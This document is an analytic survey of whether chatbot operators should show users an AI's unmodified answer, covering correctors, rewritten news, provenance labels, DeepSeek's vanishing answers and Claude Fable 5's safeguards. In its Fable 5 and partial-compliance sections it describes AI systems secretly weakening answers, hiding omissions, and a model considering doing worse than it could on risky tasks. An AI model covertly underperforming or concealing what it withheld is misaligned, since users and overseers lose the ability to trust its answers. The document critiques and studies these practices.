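Real correctors make mistakes, and Do and Geyer warn that a corrector could hide true content. They suggest letting users see the hidden text by moving the mouse over the answer, which would show the unmodified answer on request. They haven't tested this idea, and it could easily backfire.

A hypothetical corrector edits a biography with 34 claims, 15 of them false. It removes 12 of the false claims and, by mistake, 3 of the true ones. The corrected answer has 16 true claims and 3 false ones, so 84% of its claims are true, up from 56% in the original. A reader then reviews the 15 removed claims and restores those she believes. If she judges claims correctly 70% of the time, she will restore 2.1 true claims and 3.6 false ones on average. If she also believes everything the corrector kept, 73% of the claims she believes are true, compared with 84% if she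 had believed only the corrected answer.

The user's judgment is much better than guessing, but because most of the removed claims are false, most of her mistakes are false claims she believes. She would have to be right more than 80% of the time for a claim she restored to be more likely true than false. Few people could do that for a stranger's biography without looking anything up. The removed claims could still be useful as a list of things to check. When a sponsor's instruction has changed the answer, the reverse may hold, because the removed sentences are more likely to be the honest ones.

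### Readers who learn that an AI rewrote the news

An AI can also change the tone or emphasis of a whole text while keeping its individual facts. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite an article about FEMA, the US disaster agency, in four ways. Each version had a neutral or emotional tone and presented one side or both.

Four groups of 45 Americans each read one of these versions without knowing that an AI had rewritten it, and rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Khatiwada and colleagues then told them about the rewriting, showed them the original article and asked for the ratings again. Another 45 people read only the original and rated it 5.38 on average.

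| Rewritten version | Trust before learning of the rewriting | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, both sides | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| Emotional, both sides | 5.44 | 5.09 |
| Neutral, one side | 5.20 | 4.87 |
| Emotional, one side | 5.42 | 4.87 |

Before seeing the original, readers trusted even the emotional, one-sided version about as much as the separate group trusted the original, so seeing it could have improved their calibration considerably. After they saw it, their average trust was about 0.26 points lower (p = 0.042), a small fall of 0.21 standard deviations. The paper's abstract reports an improvement in trustworthiness, which doesn't match these results.

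Even the fall is uncertain, because the statistical test treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. Khatiwada and colleagues found no reliable effect of disclosure in their main analysis, which also covered ratings of bias and balance.

In the table, trust rose for the mildest rewrite and fell for the other three. This might reflect better calibration, but none of the four changes was statistically significant on its own, and the readers' other answers don't fit that explanation. When asked how much the AI had distorted, exaggerated or left out, readers of the neutral, two-sided version gave the highest average score, 4.64 out of 7. Readers of the neutral, one-sided version gave the lowest, 4.35, even though that version had dropped the opposing view. This difference may also be due to chance, but the scores give no sign that seeing the original helped people notice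 the omission.

The before-and-after design would make even a large change hard to interpret. No group rated an article twice without learning anything in between, so we can't know how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Some people may also have lowered their ratings because they guessed the researchers expected it. Everyone received the notice and the original together, so the effect of seeing the original can't be separated from the effect of learning about the AI.

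Khatiwada and colleagues also don't make clear whether the second ratings were for the rewritten article or the original. If some people rated the original, the fall could mean that learning about the AI made them distrust a text it hadn't changed. The experiment used only one article, and some participants may have paid little attention. The team discarded written answers from 115 of the 225 participants because they were off-topic, copied, AI-generated or otherwise unusable, but kept those participants' ratings.

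In the usable comments, many readers asked for clear labels and easy access to the original. When asked about AI summaries that soften distressing news, one wrote, "I want to know the tone was adjusted, not the truth." Even with a notice that the facts hadn't changed, this reader would need the original to check. Khatiwada and colleagues recommend showing the two versions side by side but haven't tested this. Their participants read the original only after reading and rating the rewritten article, so they had to compare the two largely from memory.

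### A history of edits

Some systems list every change made to an item since its creation, as a revision history does for a document. An item's provenance is where it came from and what people have done to it since. An industry standard lets editing software store this history in the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested a short history of this kind for images and videos.

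In the experiment, 595 people in the US and UK looked at nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed. They rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each image or video and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same posts with a small icon on each and rated them again. Clicking the icon opened a panel that listed who had created or edited the item, when, and what they had done. If someone had combined several images into one, the panel also showed the originals.

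Each participant saw two combined images, both deceptive. After participants had access to the histories, their trust in the images fell by 0.75 and 0.65 points, and their agreement with the false claims fell by 0.92 and 0.82. This shift towards the truth is encouraging for showing people an original. However, Feng and colleagues included no harmless combined images, so, as in the DISARM experiment, blanket distrust would have worked just as well. Adding a logo or watermark also combines images, and the researchers worry that people would distrust those too.

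About half the participants saw a feed in which some histories carried a warning. "Incomplete" meant someone had edited the item with software that didn't update the history, and "invalid" meant someone had tampered with it. Neither warning means the picture itself is false.

| State of the history | Change in trust when the claim was true | Change in trust when the claim was false |
|---|---|---|
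| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Normal histories moved trust slightly in the right direction for both kinds of claim. The warnings lowered trust in both true and false claims, so they didn't make it better placed. The three rows cover different posts, which may explain some of the differences between them. But Feng and colleagues also compared reactions to the same honest news image among people who saw it with different histories. The change in trust was 1.13 points more negative among those who saw an invalid history than among those who saw a normal one. This comparison doesn't depend on how ratings drift over time, because both groups rated the image twice.

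Feng and colleagues conclude that participants confused the credibility of the history with the credibility of the picture. Chatbot users could make a similar mistake if they took every marked change to mean that the answer was wrong. A customer might then distrust the corrected price of $60 because the display shows that a program changed it.

Participants rated their understanding of the panels at 4.11 out of 5, but their written comments were less positive. Several couldn't tell from descriptions such as "size and position adjustments" what an edit had changed. One wanted a clearer phrase than "combined media", and another wasn't sure whether the name Adobe meant that someone had manipulated the image. These people couldn't judge from the list of changes whether the changes mattered, and some asked for a larger view to compare the versions or for links to the originals.

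Users cannot judge from the size of an edit how much it changes the meaning. After France won the football World Cup in 2018, a photograph circulated that seemed to show the team's Black players in the second row at the presidential palace. It led to accusations of racial discrimination, but someone had cropped it, and the original showed Black players in the front row. An edit history would list the change as a crop, which sounds harmless, while showing the original would have refuted the accusation immediately.

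An edit history also doesn't help when an unedited image is posted with a false claim. One post in the experiment used a real photograph in which a meteor seemed to be heading into a volcano, and claimed that it had gone in. The meteor probably fell about 10 kilometres away. Since nobody had altered the photograph, even a perfect history would not have corrected the claim. Similarly, showing users a model's unmodified answer doesn't tell them where the model itself was wrong.

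### Writers who had both texts

Readers who see both versions of a news article may still not know which is more accurate. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who should have found this easier to judge, because the texts were about their own opinions (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026).

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. An AI then wrote another paragraph on each proposal, based on the writer's rating of the proposal, their notes or their own paragraph. The writers could then edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time.

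Other people then rated the writers and their paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100, without knowing that an AI might have been involved. The AI's versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. The writers said they would welcome seeming more informative but would object to seeming more extreme.

A second study, with 669 new writers, tested whether a warning changed their behaviour. Before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between the two versions, some writers had to acknowledge a notice about changes that writers tend to dislike. One example was "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others saw a notice about changes that writers tend to like, a notice about both, or no notice. Without a notice, writers edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred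 57.8% of them. None of the notices reliably changed either figure.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers prefer the AI's version. But the notices described what AI tends to do, not what it had done to the paragraph in front of the writer. Writers could compare the two texts, but nothing marked where the AI had, say, turned "this seems unfair" into "this is plainly unfair". A diff might have helped when the AI was revising the writer's own paragraph, but it would have been of little use when the AI had started from a rating or notes, because almost every word would have differed.

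The writers' preference needn't be a mistake, since someone might accept seeming slightly more extreme in exchange for a clearer paragraph. In a third study, Röttger and colleagues had the system generate several drafts and choose the one it predicted would distort the writer's political stance least. This cut the increase in perceived extremeness by about half but also removed some of the gain in clarity and confidence. Writers preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Similarly, someone who sees an unmodified answer and still chooses the delivered one may have understood both.

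Readers who see only the AI's version can't make this choice. In a game with real money, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the writer of a paragraph. They entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-written. The increase was larger when the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot (2.49 pence) than when it had changed it a little (0.58 pence). No reader saw the writer's own paragraph alongside the AI's, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the original would have lowered their trust.

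### What a diff, a highlight and a full original ask of the reader

If a corrector changed the sentence about the architect to the vague version, a diff would cross out "Paris in 1950" and insert "another country in the 1950s". A highlight would colour the new words without showing what they replaced. Showing the full original would give readers the whole draft biography, and they would have to find "Paris in 1950" in it themselves.

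Highlighting needs the least reading, but the reader has to know what the colour means and trust whoever applied it. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 participants an AI's answer about Beyoncé's films. Roughly half of the answer was wrong, and participants could read a reliable source next to it. They first saw the answer unmarked, then with six designs that used colours or numbers to show how well each part matched the source.

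All six designs raised average trust in the AI, from 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62, although its answer was still half wrong. Three of them also made accuracy seem easier to check. Trust rose among the 87 people who had rated the unmarked answer low or middling for accuracy, but fell among the 17 who had thought it accurate. Do and colleagues interpret this as calibration, and lower trust was certainly appropriate for people who had missed the errors. But people chosen for their high first ratings tend to give lower ones later anyway, and this group was small.

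In Do and Geyer's later experiment, highlighting the doubtful content didn't raise trust. The results may differ because everyone in the earlier study saw the unmarked answer first and could appreciate the highlights as an improvement, whereas each person in the later one saw only one version. An operator that tests its display by showing users several designs in a row may therefore get a more favourable result than it would in normal use.

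A diff saves the reader from searching for changes, but they still have to decide which ones matter and which version to believe. For a biography with 15 corrected claims, the reader may face 15 such decisions, and will see 15 false claims that the corrected answer alone would have left out. Most people in Mallavarapu and Gu's study of steered writing chose to open a diff, but they had requested the changes themselves. A diff works best when an intervention changes only a few words. If an AI rewrites the tone of a whole article, the diff will mark most of the page, and a deleted argument will be hard to find among the other changes.

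Readers have to do the most work when they are shown the full original. For a typical biography from Do and Geyer's experiment, they would have to read another 154 words and compare 34 claims to find the 15 or so that had changed. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the delivered answer contains nothing to compare them with. But the original keeps the context that a diff breaks up and a highlight leaves out. Someone who has read a one-sided article, for example, can follow the opposing argument in the original from beginning to end.

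Do and colleagues also tested reference numbers and highlighting that showed which parts of the source the answer had drawn on. Both designs raised trust, but people found accuracy harder to check with them than with the two plain texts (3.81 out of 7, compared with 4.29). An operator that measured only trust would have missed this problem. Some people found the markings overwhelming or distracting, and the researchers recommend letting users turn them off.

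Nobody seems to have compared a diff, a highlight and a full original on the same change, but what each requires of readers suggests where it would fit. A diff suits a corrected date or price. If the AI has changed an article's tone, a sentence describing the change, with a link to the original, would probably help readers more than a page of coloured words. If a corrector has removed a passage, readers could open the missing text from a marker in its place, ideally with the reason for the removal and a source to check. If a safeguard has withheld the passage because it is dangerous, the operator can show the marker and perhaps the reason, but not the text.

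## Answers that a safeguard blocks or replaces

A safeguard stops a chatbot from giving an answer that its operator considers dangerous or forbidden. Showing the unmodified answer may defeat the safeguard, which may exist for a good reason. Suppose the laptop owner asks the shop's assistant how to remove the old battery himself. The draft explains how, but a safeguard replaces it with advice to bring the laptop in, because a punctured lithium battery can catch fire. A link to the draft below the answer would still give him the instructions. Without the link, he can't tell whether the shop replaced the answer to keep him safe or to protect its repair business.

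### DeepSeek's disappearing answers

In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could briefly see unmodified answers, apparently by accident. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about the history of Tiananmen Square, the app began to describe the 1989 massacre, then replaced the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." In a test published by the Taipei Times (2025), the news agency AFP asked about alleged human rights abuses in Xinjiang. DeepSeek accurately listed many of the rights groups' claims, but the list vanished after a couple of seconds.

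The filter seems to have checked the text while the model was still writing it. In a later test described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates when the first letters of Liu Xiaobo's name appeared, and the whole list disappeared.

The replacement message gave no real reason for removing the draft, which had just shown that the question was within the chatbot's scope. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes users recording their screens and posting the results. The recordings show that users noticed the deletions, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on their trust.

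Users also could not rely on deletion to spot interference. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) found that the chatbot sometimes refused outright and sometimes gave the Communist Party's official line, which stayed on the screen. Someone who learned to doubt only the answers that vanished would have trusted the official line too much.

### Fable 5's visible and hidden safeguards

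Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several visible safeguards and one hidden from users. The visible ones covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, detected one of these subjects, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. According to Fortune (2026), the fear was that unrestricted access to the stronger model would help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

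Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with Fable 5, explains that the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The unmodified answer to a blocked request is therefore roughly what Mythos 5 would have written, and ordinary users never see it.

The hidden safeguard applied to requests for help building leading AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, under which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model or using a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

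Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who called the limits "secret sabotage", and several AI researchers who were just as critical. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects) that he couldn't trust the model in his own field.

His response was reasonable for someone in his position, though out of proportion to the 0.03% of traffic affected. A researcher who can't tell which answers Anthropic has weakened has to doubt every answer on the subject, including the good ones. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has no resolution. A label on each weakened answer would let her doubt only those.

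Anthropic apologised within two days and replaced the hidden safeguard with the same visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests by mistake. It concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

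The critics mostly wanted to know when safeguards were limiting Fable 5's answers. Lambert had already accepted the visible safeguards as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, although they were frustrating. He welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

Users still complained about Fable 5's visible safeguards, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent switches and refusals on harmless science questions among the complaints. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the safeguards as intentionally broad. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore get a weaker answer more often than she would under a narrow hidden safeguard, but she knows when this happens.

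### OpenAI's switch for sensitive conversations

OpenAI told users about its safeguard in advance but didn't clearly mark which answers the safeguard affected. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said they follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

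Later that month, users noticed that replies were coming from models they hadn't chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this category was broader than acute distress. Turley also said that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

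A notice available only on request is of little use to someone who doesn't suspect a switch, and a person in acute distress is unlikely to ask. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't clear when the switches happened. One user complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

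These reactions did not come from a representative group. People who post complaints are more likely to have noticed the intervention and disliked it, and users who never noticed it may have had the most misplaced trust.

### A vague answer seemed the most open refusal

An experiment on ways of refusing suggests why an operator might prefer to hide a safeguard. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in all. The questions were neutral, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine, such as helping a relative recover lost family photos or exposing someone's private conversations. For half the participants, the chatbot fully answered the questions with an innocent motive and held back on the others. For the other half, it did the reverse.

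GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. A direct refusal simply declined, an explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered something related. Partial compliance gave general information, deliberately left out the useful details, and never mentioned that anything was missing. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating | Would use again |
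|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

People rated refusals about 1.5 points more transparent when they included a reason. They rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than that, although it was the only approach that hid the fact that the chatbot was withholding something. The question asked how transparent the chatbot seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose", so the ratings were nearly the opposite of how transparent it actually was. People may have been rating their satisfaction, since transparency ratings rose and fell with satisfaction and helpfulness across all the replies.

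Participants also couldn't discover the omission, because they saw only one reply to each question and a vague answer about deleted messages looks like one that is simply short. Showing the full answer beside it would have exposed the omission and might well have lowered the transparency rating, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't ask about trust or distrust. The nearest measures are willingness to use the chatbot again and how disturbed participants felt, with disturbance rated 2.14 for partial compliance and 3.46 for direct refusal.

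The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 closely resembled partial compliance, because it gave answers that looked cooperative but were weaker than they could have been. In the experiment, people who didn't know about partial compliance preferred it to an honest refusal, but the researchers who learned of Fable 5's safeguard from the System Card were furious. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had far more at stake than people playing a role for 15 minutes. Even so, an operator who chose a safeguard by its user ratings could end up with the one that users would most resent if they found out.

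Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it keeps people safe without frustrating them. That may be true, but partial compliance also gives users no reason to look for the missing details elsewhere, and anyone who mistakes a vague answer for a complete one is relying on it too much.

### The argument for disclosure

The argument for showing the unmodified answer starts from the fact that safeguards sometimes mistakenly block or weaken answers that would have been harmless and useful, which leaves the user worse off. To allow for these mistakes, she has to judge what the safeguard did to her answer. A notice shows only that the safeguard acted. She needs the unmodified answer to see what difference it made, so the operator should provide it.

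The premise about mistakes is hard to dispute. Anthropic admits that its classifiers catch harmless requests, and a list of Nobel laureates is harmless. The user does lose something when this happens, but she isn't the only person affected by the safeguard. If it prevents a cyberattack, it protects people outside the conversation who have no say in what she sees.

The claim that she must judge the safeguard's effect could mean two things. She may only need to decide how far to rely on the answer in front of her. If Opus 4.8 has replaced Fable 5, a notice is nearly enough, because she can treat the answer like any other from Opus 4.8. Or she may want to judge whether the safeguard is worth having. She can learn very little about that from a single unmodified answer, because a harmless draft shows that the safeguard made one mistake but not how many dangerous answers it stopped.

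The argument for showing the unmodified answer is strongest when the safeguard alters the answer's content instead of withholding it. A user can recognize a refusal, but if she receives deliberately weakened code, she doesn't know which part is weak. A notice may only make her suspicious of all of it, whereas she could use the unmodified answer to see what was changed.

### Why an operator may have to withhold the text

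Blocked answers may be harmful. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups cause harm with biology. An operator that shows a blocked answer under a warning still gives it to everyone who asked. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 flagged requests come from people with harmless purposes. Showing all the blocked answers would correct 950 mistakes, but it would also give the other 50 people what the safeguard was meant to withhold.

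To show only the harmless drafts, the operator would need a better classifier than the one it already uses to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. With a better classifier, it could instead stop blocking the harmless requests.

The blocked text may also be private. If a man asks for his former partner's new address and the draft contains it, showing him the draft reveals her address, even if a label says that a safeguard removed it. Or the text may be false, such as an invented criminal record for a real person. Earlier sections covered false statements that a corrector removes, but when a safeguard removes one, some readers may assume it is true because the operator suppressed it.

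In OpenAI's case, the replaced answer may be bad for the person reading it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update in early October reduced undesirable responses in conversations about mental and emotional distress by 65–80%. This figure compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, not answers with and without routing, and it doesn't show how common the bad responses had been. But it does mean some of the older answers were worse by the company's own standards. If someone in despair sees a careful reply next to one that agrees their situation is hopeless, they may well choose the one that matches their mood.

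These objections are weak reasons to withhold DeepSeek's answer about Xinjiang, because the answer was accurate, contained no private information and summarised allegations that rights groups had already published. Whether an operator should show a withheld answer therefore depends on whom the safeguard protects, and users often have to rely on the operator's own account of that.

### Does the withheld answer show the model's real opinion?

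A user who sees text appear and then vanish can easily make the mistake of thinking that it was the model's real view and that someone censored it. Even if the withheld text is safe to publish, the user may follow it because it was withheld rather than because it is good.

DeepSeek's deletions don't fit well with the idea that deleted text is a suppressed truth. The Daily Dot described a user who asked whether Taiwan is a country. DeepSeek replied several times that Taiwan is part of China, which is the Chinese government's position, and then deleted those replies too. Anyone who treats deletion as a sign of truth would have to accept the government's claim because the app deleted it. A simpler explanation is that the filter reacted to the subject, regardless of which side the answer took.

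The model's answers also depended on the language of the question. When DW asked in Chinese about Taiwan's political parties, the chatbot repeated official slogans about national unity. In English, it gave long analyses of all four political questions in the test, though it deleted one within two seconds. This difference is a reason to doubt that the English draft shows the model's real opinion of Taiwan.

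The unmodified answer, written before any filter acts, already reflects many of the company's decisions about what the model should say, because the company has trained the model to behave in certain ways. Anthropic says it gave Mythos 5 and Fable 5 substantial further training to align their behaviour with the values in its constitution, a document about how its models should act. OpenAI says it trains its reasoning models to follow specific guidelines and policies.

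For its safety tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards against harmful answers. Even this version considered refusing or doing worse than it could on a small share of risky biology tasks. Removing all the later training leaves a program that continues text. That program can continue an argument for either side, so removing more of the training doesn't uncover an underlying opinion.

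This doesn't settle the matter, because people's opinions also come from upbringing and education, and nobody calls them fake for that reason. A better test is whether a view is stable. Someone with a real opinion about Taiwan gives much the same answer in different languages, on different days and to different listeners. Some of a model's answers might pass this test, but a single draft can't show whether they do. As earlier sections described, a model's answer can change with the random draws, and its verdict on Hegel with the reader's tastes.

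The deleted draft shows that the model could produce an accurate list of the allegations about Xinjiang, and that something other than a lack of information kept the list from the user. This is good evidence about the filter and a reason to look for the information elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the draft is correct or that the rest of what the model writes is honest. An accurate label for the draft would be "written before the political filter acted" rather than "what the model really thinks."

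### Less than the full text

An operator can give users more information than a refusal does without showing them the withheld answer. The minimum is a notice, and Fable 5's is fairly good. According to Anthropic, users see a message that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. They can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Because the notice appears only when the classifier acts, users can see which answers it affected, which a permanent warning couldn't show them.

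A stated reason helps the user judge whether the safeguard made a mistake. When Anthropic blocks a request from a developer's program, its reply includes a category for the refusal. But the category alone may be puzzling, because the classifiers also check stored memories, files and web search results. For example, a cook's recipe question might trigger the biology safeguard only because she attached a document that mentions toxins. Telling her which document triggered it would help her more than telling her the category was "biology".

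Telling the user what was left out comes closer to showing the unmodified answer. The shop's assistant could write, "I have left out the steps for removing the battery, because damaging it can start a fire." The customer then knows that the steps exist, that the rest of the answer is complete, and why he might want a professional. None of the three companies appears to offer this as a standard feature. The description would have to be vague on dangerous subjects, because a precise one may reveal the missing step. A description written by a model may also be wrong, and the user has no text to check it against.

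The operator could also publish how much difference the safeguard makes on average. Anthropic's own tests give an idea for Fable 5. On a set of hard biology problems, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%. A biologist whose harmless question went to Opus 4.8 could infer that she had probably lost something, but not much. The figures don't measure the difference for her particular question, and they were out of date by the autumn, when biology questions were going to the newer Opus 5.

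If an unmodified answer is too dangerous to show to users, auditors could review it on their behalf. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test versions of its models that have not been trained against harmful answers. It uses their findings to assess risk, not to measure how often a safeguard spoils a good answer. To measure that, auditors would need a random sample of blocked requests, the delivered and unmodified answers to each, and permission to publish how often the safeguard was wrong. They would also have to protect users' privacy.

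Users would have to trust the auditor instead of the operator, and they would still learn only about the average case. But an auditor with this access could find an intervention that users can't detect from the answer. Users learned of Fable 5's hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had described it on one page of the 319-page System Card.

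## Two or more AI answers that disagree

A user who opens the unmodified answer and sees that it differs from the delivered one must decide which to believe, or whether to look further. Researchers have put people in similar positions using second opinions, panels of AI advisers and chatbots that contradict themselves. How much a second answer can help depends on how often each answer is right and how often both make the same mistake.

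### What a careful reader could gain

Suppose a reader asks 100 factual questions and sees both answers to each. These invented figures describe an intervention that usually helps:

| Which answer is right | Do the answers agree? | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 55 |
| Only the delivered one | No | 25 |
| Only the unmodified one | No | 5 |
| Neither, and both make the same mistake | Yes | 5 |
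| Neither, and they make different mistakes | No | 10 |

The answers agree on 60 questions, and the delivered answer is right on 55 of those (92%). They differ on the other 40, where the delivered answer is right on only 25 (62.5%). A difference is therefore a useful warning, but the reader can't tell from it what the right answer is. If she always follows the delivered answer, she gets 80 questions right. If she picks one at random whenever they differ, she gets 70 right on average, made up of the 55 where the answers agree and are right and half of the 30 where they differ and one is right.

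To beat 80 by choosing between the answers, she would have to choose correctly in more than 25 of those 30 cases. Even if she always chose correctly, she would only reach 85, because neither answer is right on 15 questions.

She gains much more by checking. If she looks up all 40 questions on which the answers differ, and always finds the truth, she catches 15 of the delivered answer's 20 mistakes and scores 95. Without the unmodified answers, she could check 40 questions at random, but she would catch only about 8 mistakes and score 88. A reader who can't check gains nothing from seeing that the answers differ, and she loses 10 points if it leads her to guess.

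These figures also assume that the two answers seldom make the same mistake. On a question with only two possible answers, such as battery or laptop, two wrong answers are always the same, so all 15 questions that both get wrong would count as agreement. The delivered answer would then be right on 55 of 70 questions when the two agree (79%) and on 25 of 30 when they differ (83%), so a difference would no longer be a warning. If the answers came from two advisers with the same success rates but unrelated mistakes, the delivered answer would be right 86% of the time when they agree and 73% when they differ, and a difference would again be a warning. Two answers from one model are likely to share mistakes, and they also sometimes differ by chance, which adds false alarms.

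### Agreement looks like confirmation

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) deals with systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient. It advises clinicians not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion. A later agent adds assurance only if it rechecks the source material and contributes new evidence, notices missing information or challenges an unsupported claim. An unmodified answer isn't designed to do any of these things.

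People seem to give such agreement more weight than it deserves. In the used-car experiment described earlier, Mishra and colleagues got every verdict from the same model, GPT-5.1. When its verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications agreed, showing them to participants raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The sum of these shares, calculated as with the reliance ratios, went from 1.08 to 1.05, so people were no better at telling good advice from bad.

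When the two verdicts differed, people followed 69% of the right advice and overrode about 46% of the wrong advice, whether or not they saw the display. They may not have known what a disagreement meant, since nobody told them whether it made the advice less reliable.

Following the AI more often was a good strategy here. Participants who always followed it would have been right about 75% of the cars, while the four groups averaged between 62% and 67%. When participants overrode the AI, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right. A display that reassures people can therefore improve their decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are, and worsen them when it isn't.

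Mishra and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. An operator could also offer a link to the unmodified answer only when it reaches a different conclusion, though regular users might soon assume that the answers agreed when there was no link. The operator would also need a reliable way to tell a different conclusion from different wording.

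Asking a chatbot twice can give people the same reassurance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, then tried them again with follow-up prompts. In the second round, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answer in only 3. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

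### Second opinions and general distrust

Disagreement had a much stronger effect when the second answer came from someone else. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI judged each of the 20 reviews and got 15 right. In the first experiment, with 428 people in the US, one group saw only the AI's verdicts. Three other groups also saw the verdicts of people who had judged the reviews without the AI. In those three groups, the second opinions agreed with the AI 77%, 51% and 30% of the time.

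Second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI and increased under-reliance in all three groups. People followed the AI's wrong verdicts 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right ones 6 points more often when the second opinions usually agreed with it. Both effects were larger with the second opinions that disagreed most. Accuracy didn't change reliably in any group.

The fall in over-reliance was twice the size of the rise in under-reliance, which sounds like a good bargain. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller effect applied to many more reviews:

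$$0.25 \times 12.0 - 0.75 \times 6.1 \approx -1.6 \text{ percentage points of accuracy}$$

The same two shifts would cancel out if the AI were right about 66% of the time, and would help users if it were right less often. If an unmodified answer makes users this wary, whether it helps them depends on how reliable the delivered answers are.

Results for individual reviews suggest that the wariness was indiscriminate. When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people became less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement didn't make them more likely to follow it. This is nearly the reverse of the used-car result, possibly because the car buyers still received a single overall recommendation, whereas the second opinion on a film review was a complete alternative that people could adopt. An unmodified answer is also a complete alternative, so its effect may be closer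 to that of the second opinions.

Lu and colleagues' participants can hardly have thought much about the reviews. Each was nearly 300 words long, so reading all 20 would take more than 20 minutes at an ordinary pace, but half the participants finished the whole task in under three minutes. So the experiment mostly shows how people combine two verdicts when they have barely looked at the evidence. Many chatbot users may do the same with trivial questions, but someone about to spend several hundred dollars on a laptop has a reason to read more closely.

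A second experiment, with 516 people, varied the supposed source of the second opinions. Some participants were told that the opinions came from another person, and others that they came from another AI trained with a different algorithm. All of the opinions were in fact the same human ones as before. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were reliably less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's verdicts. The label made no detectable difference to reliance, so people may react mainly to whether a second answer agrees with the first. But neither label gave them much reason to prefer one source, and neither indicated that one answer was an altered version of the other.

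### A second answer with its own reasons

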